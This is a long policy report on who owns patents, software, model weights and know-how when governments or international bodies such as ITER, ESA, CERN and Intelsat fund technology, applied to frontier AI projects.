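In March 2026 Moderna agreed to pay $950 million, and up to $1.3 billion more if the Federal Circuit upholds the ruling, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). The $1.3 billion better indicates what section 1498 is worth to Moderna, because the $950 million settled litigation worldwide and also covered another vaccine, as ip fray's *Moderna appeals to save $1.3 billion patent dispute payout* (2026) explains.

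The Justice Department supports Moderna, arguing that the government benefits when it receives the goods it paid for, even if it then gives them to the public. Seventeen former judges, former officials and scholars take the other side in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus of Former Judges, Former Officials, and Academic Scholars*. The government's reading seems more natural for a contract in which the Army ordered, paid for and directed the distribution of every dose. But that reading could be expensive for taxpayers, because the patent owners have also sued the United States.

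The Federal Circuit heard the appeal in early November 2026 and has not yet ruled. Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* reports that one judge repeatedly asked why Moderna's work was not "for the government", but questions at a hearing only weakly predict the ruling.

If the Delaware ruling stands, an AI lab could be immune from patent suits when officials use its model but not when the government offers the same model to the public. A lab building a public service would then be wise to ask the government to cover any damages.

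A supplier also cannot assume that its customer's patent licence covers it. Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports that Moderna tried to rely on the government's licence from Northwestern University and failed. In the mouse case, however, the government's licence did protect the laboratory.

#### Copying software beyond the licence

Section 1498 has a similar rule for copyright. The owner may receive little under it, as the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. US* (2026) shows. In 2013 the government bought licences for a program that combined military health records. The licences covered 64 processor cores at $10,447 each and allowed one backup copy. The government's contractor made thousands of unauthorised copies, and the trial court found that the government had exceeded its licence by 290,334 cores.

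At the licence price, those cores would have cost about $3 billion, but the trial court awarded $12.7 million for all the infringement. It based the award on a hypothetical negotiation just before the copying began, and decided that the government would have had the stronger position because the program was of little value to it and a cheaper alternative existed.

In July 2026 the Federal Circuit approved the use of an imaginary negotiation but set aside part of the award. The trial court had wrongly assumed that the negotiators knew the government would later abandon the program. The owner has asked for a rehearing, according to Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026), so the award could still change.

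An agency that copied a model's weights onto more servers than its licence allowed might argue for a similar discount. The lab could have even more trouble getting paid than the software company did, because it may have no copyright in the weights. The contract should therefore state what the agency owes for each extra copy.

### Taking a trade secret

Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, which are the main protection for weights. If the government uses or discloses a trade secret without the right to, the owner may have a claim under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use.

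The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in order to sell pesticides. A 1978 law let the EPA consider one company's data when it assessed a competitor's product, and publish some of the data. The Court held that trade secrets could be property, and that whether the government had taken them depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted them:

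- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law did not promise to keep the safety data confidential, so there was no taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, companies could designate data as trade secrets and the law guaranteed confidentiality. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- After that, companies knew how the EPA might use their data and accepted those conditions when they applied, so there was again no taking.

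Even for the middle period, Monsanto could only claim compensation and could not stop the EPA from using the data. The benefit to competitors did not matter, because Congress had a public purpose in avoiding duplicate research and getting products to market sooner.

An agency's promise to keep an AI lab's weights confidential would normally be in the contract. If the agency broke that promise by giving the weights to a competitor, the lab could claim breach of contract and perhaps a taking. If the contract gave the agency unlimited rights, the lab would probably have no claim. Even a lab with a good claim would find it hard to prove the value of a model that its next release was about to replace.

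The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's confidential information without authorisation, but it does not restrict an agency's internal use of that information, as the Court pointed out in *Monsanto*. Companies cannot sue under the Act, but the Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that they can ask a judge to review an agency's decision to release their information. A lab that learns of an unlawful release before it happens may be able to prevent it.

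### Could the government order a lab to hand over its model?

If the lab has the only copy of the weights, the government needs a power to make it deliver them. The closest is probably the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the law's main powers. The president can require a company to fill defence orders before others, and agencies regularly use this power, including for software. The president can also make companies accept contracts, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

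These powers do not transfer title. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

An order for model weights would probably lead to an argument about what the lab sells. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A lab that sells only online access would argue that it does not supply weights. The government could answer that the Act's definition of "materials" includes technical information needed to use a product.

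Some agencies believe the Act lets them make companies accept orders for products the companies do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, thinks the Act would have to be clearer to give them that power. An order for know-how would be harder still to enforce, because it would bind the company but not its engineers, who could resign.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms for using its Claude models. Anthropic was resisting their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use the models, not who owned or held them. Rozenshtein considered an order to drop contractual restrictions easier to defend than an order to retrain the model.

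The courts have instead considered the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A California judge ruled against the label in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it the following month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). These rulings do not help an agency that wants a lab's technology, because the label is meant to exclude a supplier.

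Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that the Defense Production Act's powers were still untested against frontier models in September and that the Act was due to expire in December 2026. An agency signing a multi-year contract should not depend on the Act.

### The F-35's missing data

The US military owns its F-35 fighter aircraft but lacks some of the technical data it needs to maintain them. When the Pentagon launched the programme, it expected the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, to support the aircraft throughout their lives, and did not acquire all the data it would need to do the work itself. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, called this "a serious mistake".

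In 2014, GAO recommended a long-term IP strategy for the programme, including a list of the data the government needed and what they would cost. In September 2023, it reported that the department still had not decided how much of the contractors' work to take over or obtained the data needed to do so. Congress had told the military services to take charge of supporting the aircraft by October 2027.

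GAO found that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions only about 55% of the time in March 2023, far below the programme's goals. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. The Defense Department expected to spend $1.3 trillion to operate and support the fleet over its lifetime. Missing data was only part of the problem, and GAO also blamed delays in opening repair depots and shortages of spare parts and training.

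The legal powers described above would help little here. Section 1498 might let the Air Force make a patented part, but the Air Force would still need the drawings. By the time the department knows which ones it needs, it may have to buy them from the only company that has them.

#### The fight over repair data

Congress has considered giving the military a general right to repair its equipment. In 2025 the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill both included provisions requiring contractors to share repair information on reasonable terms. Industry groups objected that this would threaten companies' IP and discourage them from working with the defence department. Negotiators removed both provisions from the final bill that December.

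Supporters tried again in 2026. In June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with an amendment on access to repair data, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps' second most senior officer complained in a July letter about the effect of contractors' restrictions on repair data. In late October, *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) described a conflict between the military's demand for data and companies' fear of losing revenue and control of their IP.

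Even a successful repair law might leave a government unable to correct many faults in AI models. A mechanic can replace a faulty pump by following a manual, but correcting a model may require further training, with data and methods that the lab regards as its most valuable secrets.

### What someone with only the weights would lack

Suppose an agency obtains a frontier model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy the file in less than 15 minutes. Running the model would take much more preparation. If each of the agency's AI chips has 192 gigabytes of memory, it needs at least six chips to hold one copy, plus more memory for users' conversations.

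The agency also needs serving code, a form of inference code that divides the model among the chips and handles many users' requests at once. A model with an unpublished design may need code that only the lab has. The agency would also need the exact table that converts words into numbers, because the model would produce nonsense with the wrong one. Safety filters and the tools that let a model search files or run programs are often separate from the model too.

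| What the agency has | What it can do | What it would still struggle to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Store them, or try to write code to run them | Provide a reliable service |
| Weights, serving code and hardware | Run and test the current model | Correct serious faults |
| The above, plus fine-tuning code and suitable data | Adapt the model to new tasks | Train a successor from the beginning |
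| The above, plus the full training code, data and computing power | Attempt a successor | Solve problems that the lab never wrote down |
| The above, plus experienced staff | Continue without the lab | Match the lab's pace without a similar budget |

To train a successor, the agency would need the data pipeline (the programs that collect, clean and select the training material), the right to use that material, and people who can keep a large training run going. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta described a 54-day period of training on up to 16,384 chips in which the run stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of hardware faults. Only three needed significant manual work, because Meta had automated most of the recovery. A team with Meta's training code but without its recovery tools and experience could have spent much of those 54 days restarting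 the run.

A government can lose know-how even for technology it owns outright. In 2009 GAO reported that the US nuclear weapons agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material it needed to refurbish warheads. The agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had since retired or left. The agency spent $69 million addressing the problem, and the warhead programme fell about a year behind.

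### How to secure the files and the know-how in advance

One common precaution is escrow, in which the lab deposits its files with an independent agent. The agent releases them to the agency if a specified event occurs, such as the lab going bankrupt or ending support for the model. Until then, the lab keeps its secrets, which makes escrow easier to negotiate than immediate delivery.

Escrow can fail if the two sides disagree about whether the event that triggers release has happened. A sharp price rise or a change in the lab's usage policy may leave the agency unable to keep using the technology, but neither triggers a release unless the contract lists it. The deposit may also be incomplete or out of date, so the lab should renew it with every major version, and someone should check that it works. The contract also has to give the agency a licence that takes effect on release. US bankruptcy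 law can preserve a licensee's existing rights, but it does not create rights that the contract left out.

Frontier weights also need much better security than ordinary escrowed software, because foreign governments may try to steal them. The agency could store an encrypted copy while the escrow agent holds the key. The file would then be near the hardware that would run it, but the agency could not use it until the agent released the key.

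Under scheduled delivery, the agency orders specified files at fixed dates and withholds part of the payment until they arrive. This avoids arguments about when the agent should release the files, and the agency does not have to rely on a deferred ordering clause that may expire or omit background software. The lab will probably charge more, since it loses bargaining power and has another copy to worry about. Delivery makes most sense for a model that an essential public service could not run without.

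Documentation is cheaper than either and should include failed experiments, changes made during training and the reasons for them. But people can only record what they know to be important. Scientists at Los Alamos who investigated the Fogbank problem found that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the earlier workers had not recognised. AI engineers may also not know that a result depends on an oddity in their data or an old version of a program.

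Government staff can learn more by working alongside the lab's engineers than by reading their notes. The contract could place government staff on the teams that run, test and fine-tune the model, and give them more responsibility over time. This takes up the engineers' time, and the lab may object to outsiders seeing its methods. The government also has to keep the people it trains, which is hard because a frontier lab can usually pay them far more. Several people should therefore learn each job and keep practising it after the project ends.

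The best evidence that the transfer has worked is that a second team, which did not help create the model, can rebuild it using only the delivered files and instructions. The team could first run the model on government hardware and compare its performance with the lab's version, then repeat a fine-tuning job, and finally train a much smaller model with the delivered code and data. The results will rarely match exactly, because small differences in hardware and the order of calculations can change a model's weights. The contract should specify which tests the rebuilt model must pass and how much variation is acceptable.

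A small rebuild will not reveal every problem that appears on thousands of chips, and a full one could cost as much as the original training. The second team will also see many of the lab's secrets, so it would be safest to use government employees or a company that does not compete with the lab. The rebuild should happen before the final payment, while the lab's engineers are still available and the lab has a financial reason to supply whatever is missing.

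## How do international projects divide rights between members and contractors?

An international project has to divide rights twice. The project and its contractor decide who owns what the contractor creates, as in a national contract. The member states also have to decide which of them may use it and for what, even though their companies may compete with the contractor. For example, a Korean manufacturer might accept that Japan helped pay for its new method but still object to a Japanese rival selling it.

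### ITER

Seven members are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community. They provide much of it as finished components, which each member buys from contractors through its own domestic agency. No member makes every part, so each would need the others' technology to build its own reactor.

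The IP annex to the project's treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), allows whoever generates an invention to own it in every country. Whether a member's government or its contractor is the owner depends on that member's own law, so in the United States the Bayh-Dole Act and the Energy Department's waivers still affect ownership.

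Suppose a Korean firm invents a welding method while making part of the reactor. Korea must ensure that the other members, and the ITER Organization that runs the project, get a free and irrevocable licence for publicly sponsored fusion research. The other members can also get a licence for commercial fusion, on terms at least as good as the owner offers anyone else, and pass it on to their own companies for use at home. A Japanese company could use the method in a power station in Japan, but the annex would not entitle it to do so in Brazil. For uses outside fusion, such as shipbuilding, the annex only encourages the owner to license the method.

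The commercial licence has no fixed price. If the owner has never licensed the method, there is nothing to compare its offer with, and the two sides could argue for years about which terms are "no less favorable".

#### Background and know-how

The annex's terms for background depend on whether it is secret. If the welding method relied on an older patent that ITER needed, the other members would get a free licence to the patent for public fusion research. If the method relied on a secret recipe, only the ITER Organization would get a free licence, and only to build, run and repair the reactor. The owner would have to use its "best efforts" to sell the other members a licence or the finished part. An AI lab would probably prefer these terms to most of the American ones, because its most valuable background is secret.

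Know-how counts as IP under the annex only if it is documented, so members have no licence to the Korean welders' undocumented know-how.

#### From the treaty to the contract

Contractors do not sign the ITER treaty, so members have to put matching terms in their contracts. The US Department of Energy attaches the whole treaty to its contract for running Idaho National Laboratory. Fusion for Energy, the European domestic agency, has an optional clause that makes foreground intellectual property the joint property of the agency and the contractor, although the treaty's intellectual property annex does not require this. Two firms doing similar work for ITER can therefore have different ownership rights.

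Any member except Euratom, the host, may leave once the treaty has been in force for ten years. A departing member must still pay its share of the construction cost. Existing licences continue, so it can keep using the others' technology for the licensed purposes, and they can keep using what it contributed. Licences to companies from non-member countries must follow rules that the members adopt unanimously.

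### The European Space Agency

ESA hires companies in its member states to develop satellites, rockets and software. ESA's *Rules on Information, Data and Intellectual Property* (2014) leave ownership with the contractor, because ESA considers whoever created the technology best placed to exploit it. The detailed terms below come from the second revision of the contract conditions, which ESA has since revised again.

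If ESA pays for all the work, the price of using the result depends on the purpose:

- ESA's own requirements: free for ESA, for the states that take part in the programme, and for companies and institutions in those states.
- A participating state's own public needs in space, such as a national weather satellite: a reduced price that reflects what the members have already paid.
- Academic research: free, unless this would harm the contractor's "legitimate commercial interests".
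- Anything else: the market price, and the contractor may refuse on the same ground.

A contractor that refuses normally has to show every three years that its commercial interests still justify the refusal. If the contractor shared the cost of the work, participating states have no right to a reduced price for their own public needs, and ESA's *Partly Funded Contracts (Part II B)* indicates that the agency has less power to make the contractor assign its rights.

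If ESA wants to use a contractor's background intellectual property outside the contracted project, it has to pay the market price. The contractor should identify this background before the contract ends. Otherwise, ESA treats everything the contractor used as if it had been developed in the project, until the contractor proves that it wasn't. An AI lab that forgot to list its base model would have to prove this from old training records.

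A contractor reports on its progress in exploiting a fully funded result at least twice, three and ten years after ESA accepts the work. If it is not exploiting the result effectively, ESA may look for another company and make the contractor license the result to that company. If nobody suitable comes forward, ESA can demand title, which an American agency cannot do through march-in. ESA can also require ownership of software it needs for its operations, and the contractor then gets a free licence to use it.

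ESA's conditions go further than most in dealing with files and know-how. Where the contract requires it, the contractor puts its source code in escrow, to be released if the contractor becomes insolvent, fails to remedy a serious breach or transfers its rights in the software. ESA may also hire a second company to supply the same product, and the original contractor must provide technical know-how at ESA's expense. The contractor may object if the second company is less skilled in the technology, and a frontier lab could raise that objection against almost any replacement.

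### CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, publishes its scientific results, so physicists in member states do not need a licence to read them, but ownership of the software it buys depends on how that software was developed. In its guidance on buying software, *The licence agreement says that the contractor owns the intellectual property*, CERN accepts that a supplier normally owns a standard product and any improvements that CERN did not request or pay for. If a supplier writes software specifically for CERN, or the two develop it together, CERN expects to own the foreground, which is the intellectual property created during that work.

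CERN's knowledge-transfer policy requires a written agreement when the laboratory passes on technology for commercial use or for research outside particle physics, so the terms can vary between technologies. CERN can also give up its rights, as it did in 1993 when it put the World Wide Web software in the public domain.

### The European Union's programmes

Horizon Europe gives rights mainly to the organisations that take part in a project, even though all the EU's member states help to pay for it. Under the European Commission's model agreement, participants may use each other's results free of charge for their own part of the project, and on "fair and reasonable" terms if they need them to exploit their own results. Under the regulation's definition, those terms depend on factors such as the value of the technology and how long the partner wants to use it (European Union, 2024).

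The same two levels of access apply to background, but a participant can restrict access or ask for payment if it tells its partners before it signs. A lab could therefore join a project and give its partners little access to its base model.

EU institutions may use the results of Horizon-funded projects free of charge to develop and monitor policy, but not commercially. National governments generally get a similar right only in civil security research. Portugal's health ministry, for example, would have no automatic right to use a diagnostic model that a German hospital developed with a Horizon grant.

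The Commission can object to a participant transferring results, or licensing them exclusively, to a company in a country that has not joined the programme, if the funding call gives it that right. The right does not cover non-exclusive licences. The partners' consortium agreement usually determines what a participant keeps if it leaves. Under DESCA, a widely used model agreement, a participant that leaves with its partners' consent keeps access to results produced before it left, while one that its partners remove for breaking the agreement loses its access.

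The European Science Foundation's *Guidelines for Addressing Intellectual Property Challenges* (2025) reports recurring IP problems in several EU-funded projects, where partners still had to negotiate to reconcile different national rules and institutional policies despite the common template.

#### The European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund uses stricter terms because its results have military uses. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gives participants ownership of the results of research grants, but the EU owns the results of research it buys through procurement. National authorities get free access to a special report on each research project and may use it for defence and security purposes. Governments usually need an agreement with the owner to use the technology itself.

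No country outside the programme may control or restrict the results, which can rule out some background. Under the regulation's preamble, a project to upgrade existing equipment is eligible only if no such country can use restrictions on existing information to stop the work (European Union, 2021). If a European missile contained American guidance software that nobody could modify without the US government's permission, a project to improve that software could be ineligible.

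Foreign-controlled companies can take part if they meet extra conditions. *Defense Intelligence Europe*, from the French defence research institute IRSEM, reports that the first two years of funding showed this was possible, but the Commission had to check such companies carefully.

A participant that wants to transfer ownership of results outside the programme must notify the Commission. If the transfer would harm the EU's security interests or the fund's objectives, the Commission will demand its money back, according to an official answer in the European Parliament's *Mechanism to control exports of products* (2021). Repayment might not deter a company that had received €5 million for technology a foreign buyer valued at €500 million. National export controls would then matter much more than the grant agreement.

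### Intelsat

Intelsat began as an intergovernmental organisation that ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. Under its 1971 treaties, it had two kinds of member, states and the national telecommunications bodies that invested in the system. Its operating agreement limited the organisation to the rights in inventions "necessary in the common interests" of itself and its investors.

Intelsat's contractors kept ownership of their inventions. Intelsat had the right to see all of these inventions and could let its investors, and anyone else in a member state, use them free of charge with the satellite system. Users had to agree on fair and reasonable terms with the owner for any other purpose. Intelsat could obtain rights to a contractor's background technology on similar terms, but only if the contractor was free to grant them and the new work was unusable without them.

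The board could relax these rules on use if insisting on them would harm Intelsat, for example because a contractor had already made conflicting promises to another company. A departing investor received the value of its share and kept any rights that would normally outlast its membership, unless Intelsat had compensated it for them.

### Where the terms agree and differ

| Arrangement | Who owns new results | Who may use them | Background | Transfer outside the membership | What a departing member or participant keeps |
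|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Whoever creates them; the ITER Organization owns its staff's work | Members: free for public fusion research, on licence for commercial fusion | Free research licence if needed and not secret; secrets free only to the ITER Organization | Under rules adopted unanimously | Its existing licences, and its duty to license others |
| ESA (fully funded) | The contractor, but ESA can demand title in some cases | ESA: free; participating states: reduced price for public space needs | Free for the project, market price for other ESA work | National export law applies | The IP clauses have no specific rule |
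| CERN | The supplier for standard products; CERN for software made for it | Everyone can read published science; technology needs an agreement | Under the supplier's licence | Under the individual agreement | Access to published science, and any licences that continue |
| Horizon Europe | The participant that creates them | Partners: free for the project, fair terms for exploitation; EU bodies: free for policy | The same as for results, unless restricted in advance | The Commission may object in some projects | Depends on the consortium agreement |
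| European Defence Fund | The participant, or the EU if it bought the research | National authorities: a free report on research; otherwise by agreement | Foreign restrictions can make a project ineligible | Notification, and repayment if security suffers | Depends on the project's agreements |
| Intelsat (1971) | The contractor | Members: free for the satellite system, fair terms for other uses | Fair terms, only if needed to use the results | The licences covered users in member states only | Rights that would normally continue |

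Whoever creates a result usually owns it. CERN is the clearest exception, and ESA and the European Defence Fund also depart from the rule where the public body needs control. ITER, ESA and Intelsat all let members use results free or at low cost for the project's shared purpose and make them pay for other uses. The EU programmes give member states much weaker rights to use results. The projects share no common rule for transfers to outsiders or for members that leave.

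These terms may have been easier to accept because a promise to license competitors did not threaten anyone's current sales. Commercial fusion was decades away when the members signed the ITER treaty in 2006. Frontier AI labs, by contrast, already compete to sell the technology that a joint project would develop. Limiting a licence to one field, as ITER does with fusion, would also be hard because a general-purpose model can write software, analyse satellite images and answer legal questions.

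### When members could not use what they had paid for

Little public evidence exists about IP disputes inside these projects, partly because arbitration is usually private. The available cases mostly concern access to technology, and they show that paying for a project does not guarantee a member the use of the resulting technology.

Britain had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, when it voted to leave the EU. Galileo has an open signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one for governments. In 2018 the EU took the position that, as a non-member, Britain could negotiate some access to the encrypted signal but could not help to build its most sensitive security systems. The British government decided not to rely on the encrypted signal for defence. Britain's continued membership of the European Space Agency, which was managing Galileo's development,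 did not help because the EU set the security rules.

ITER's protection for departing members might not have helped Britain either, because Britain took part through Euratom and was never a member itself. The annex lets Euratom pass its licences on to institutions within its territory, and Britain left that territory in 2020. An international AI project that admits a regional bloc as one member should set out what happens if a country leaves the bloc.

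Equal rights can be worth more to some members than to others. In Intelsat's *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969), Poland's observer complained that countries whose industries could not supply satellite equipment would "pay twice" for being less developed. Intelsat awarded contracts to the best bidder, wherever it was based, so a country without a space industry helped pay for the satellites but won little of the work. Such a country would also have had little use for a free licence to the inventions.

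Shared rights can also disappear when a private company takes over. Intelsat's satellites passed to a company in 2001, and a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to protect the member states' interests. These include frequencies at particular positions in orbit, which the members call their "Common Heritage". According to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026), several positions have been lost in recent years. The members amended their treaty to protect the frequencies if the company gave them up, misused them or went bankrupt. But the national authority responsible for registering one position asked to cancel it four days before the amendment took effect. Members that leave a jointly funded AI model with one company, under one country's law, could lose it in much the same way, although orbital positions are not IP.

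### Export controls and secrecy

A member with a licence to use a technology may still need an export licence from the owner's government. The ITER treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, grants members wide rights to use each other's technology, but it does not require any member to transfer technology against its own export laws. If the Korean firm's welding method became a controlled technology, Japan would still have its licence, but Korea could lawfully stop the firm from sending the instructions.

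Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as exporting it to that colleague's country. A joint project might therefore need government permission before all its engineers can read the same code.

ESA has a board of member-state representatives that reviews technology transfers outside its member states. The board can veto a transfer only if ESA owns the technology. If a contractor owns it, the board can only make a recommendation to the contractor's national authority. By leaving title with contractors, ESA therefore also leaves most control over exports with individual governments.

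The contractor bears much of the risk of failing to obtain a required export licence. Under the contract conditions, ESA may treat this failure as the contractor's fault and terminate the contract. The conditions excuse some other failures if the cause was beyond the contractor's control, but not this one. After termination, ESA can hire a replacement at the first contractor's expense, up to a limit. The first contractor must do everything in its power to let the replacement use the IP it needs, except that the first contractor cannot hand over anything its government has forbidden it to export.

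The F-35 fighter shows how a government can keep control of software in a joint project with allies. Britain contributed about $2 billion to the aircraft's development, more than any other foreign partner, and asked for the source code so that it could modify the aircraft itself. In 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that the United States would not give the code to any partner, and would instead make software changes for them at an American facility. American government purpose rights can cover a joint defence programme, but they do not oblige the United States to share anything with its partners.

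A government can also introduce new controls after a project has begun. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished AI models to many countries. In May, before most of the requirements applied, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. A member that relied on copying a model's weights from an American server could lose that option between one version of the model and the next. The safest response is to store copies in more than one member's territory early on, although each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

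Similarly, if a member classifies a result, companies and staff without the right security clearance cannot see it, whatever their licence allows. Secrecy can also affect contract disputes, because under ESA's conditions security restrictions can limit the evidence that the parties must give the dispute board.

### Enforcing rights against an international body

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so that no member can control them through its own judges. A contractor may therefore be unable to get a court order to stop the organisation from giving the contractor's trade secrets to a competitor. EU programmes are an exception, because participants can sue the Commission in the EU's own courts.

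International bodies' immunity is not always complete. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that these bodies generally have the same immunity in American courts as foreign governments, which people can often sue over commercial activities. A body's founding treaty can give it stronger protection. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights allowed German courts to uphold ESA's immunity in an employment case, mainly because the workers had other reasonable ways to pursue their claims.

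ESA's contractors can take disputes to arbitration. A five-member board, made up of two people from each side and the agency's industrial ombudsman, can hear the dispute first and has two months to decide. A party that disagrees can take the case to independent arbitrators, whose decision is final. This process gives the contractor a real remedy in a dispute over royalties, but it is much less useful after a leak of confidential information, because an award of money cannot restore secrecy.

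ITER's members have no guaranteed way to get a binding decision against each other. If one member refuses another a licence, the second can ask the chair of the project's council to mediate, but arbitration requires both to agree. INTELSAT's members, by contrast, had to take unresolved legal disputes to arbitration under the 1971 treaties. A country that depended on a shared AI model would have good reason to insist on mandatory arbitration.

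A contractor also needs to know who will pay if it wins a claim. ITER's annex requires the organisation to pay compensation if it misuses confidential background information, but the members are not liable for the organisation's debts. If the organisation owes non-contractual damages that exceed its funds, the members must consult about raising the budget and must agree unanimously to any increase. Waiving the organisation's immunity also requires unanimity, although the treaty requires a waiver when immunity would impede justice and waiving it would do no harm. Intelsat's investors, by contrast, had to cover unpaid claims in proportion to their shares.

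Creditors of an international body can lose money if its member states are not liable for its debts. When the International Tin Council, which tried to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the member states. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the members were not liable for the council's debts. An AI lab that gives its model weights to an international body should therefore ask for a guarantee from the members as well as an arbitration clause, because the value of a leaked frontier model could easily exceed the body's assets.

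## Who would own the weights, code and know-how of a frontier lab working for a public project?

No government or international body has announced a contract for a frontier lab to build a new frontier model mainly with public money, so ownership would depend on the terms the lab and its public funder agreed. They could borrow from American procurement rules, the ITER treaty or the Genesis Mission templates, but none of these was written to divide rights in model weights, which cost billions of dollars to produce and can be copied in minutes.

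### What proposals for public AI projects say

Researchers have proposed several public or international projects to build advanced AI. Most proposals cover voting and security in more detail than IP.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty, has the clearest ownership rule. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A new international body would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI. The body would own the IP in its work, "including the resulting models", and could pass IP rights to a private company only by a two-thirds vote.

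The draft covers work done "by" the international body, but the hired companies would do most of it. The body would need each company to assign its rights in that work and to license any technology it brought to the project.

The voting rule could also let the United States transfer the IP to an American company without any other country's support. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the eight other founding countries 15% between them, and countries that agree not to train frontier models 10%. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes. If companies bought all of that 23% and the body counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which would be enough to approve the transfer. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founding members,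 but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

The plan takes Intelsat as its model. An earlier paper, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), notes that Intelsat's first members had free access to all its inventions and technical data. The paper suggests that an AGI project might limit full access to a few founding members, but does not settle which technologies the project should share.

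*Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank CFG, proposes a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. The plan concentrates on who gets the models. The institution would at first publish its models openly. As the models became more dangerous, it would license the weights to qualified firms in exchange for funding, and it would keep the riskiest models on its own servers and sell access to them. Companies that helped pay for a programme could receive "partial IP rights", which might mean anything from a share of royalties to joint ownership of the weights.

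The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is a plan for countries that could not afford to build frontier models alone. It focuses more on secrecy, because frontier labs rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents. Any agreement would have to protect the partners' existing IP and require them to share what they develop together, including industrial secrets. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

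*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The paper has no terms on IP, although the institution would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, which belong to companies. Its rules on know-how are stricter than those in the other plans. Staff would sign non-disclosure agreements, backed by the threat of prison, and could not work on similar projects after leaving.

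The plans are weakest on the lab's existing technology. The *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposal, for example, expects companies to contribute a "portion" of their IP to a consortium run by states. Which portion they contribute could decide whether the project works, since a lab could hand over a hundred patents and withhold the training methods it depends on.

### What the public gets from models it has already funded

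Most of these questions don't arise for Apertus, a Swiss language model, because no private lab built it. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They made the first version's architecture, weights, training data and training recipes public, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The latest version came out in July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence (CSCS, 2026), which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially.

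People who download Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* also have to accept an acceptable use policy on the download page. But Apache 2.0 lets them pass the model on, and the policy may be hard to enforce against later users who never agreed to it.

South Korea subsidizes private companies to build national AI models. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to share 200 billion won of support, including data and computing power, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the ministry gave the teams credit for proposing to let other companies use their models commercially.

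The resulting licences differ a good deal, as Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*, found by comparing three of them:

- SK Telecom released A.X K1 under Apache 2.0, so other companies can adapt it and distribute their versions.
- Upstage allows the same with Solar Open 2, but any adapted model that a company distributes must have a name beginning with "Solar".
- LG lets companies use and modify K-EXAONE commercially, but they need a separate agreement to supply the model, or an adapted version, to a third party commercially.

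A hospital could therefore run K-EXAONE on its own computers, but a firm that wanted to sell adapted copies to hospitals would have to negotiate with LG. A government that wants the public to have particular rights should specify the licence terms in the funding agreement, because a promise of "openness" leaves the developer a lot of choice over those terms.

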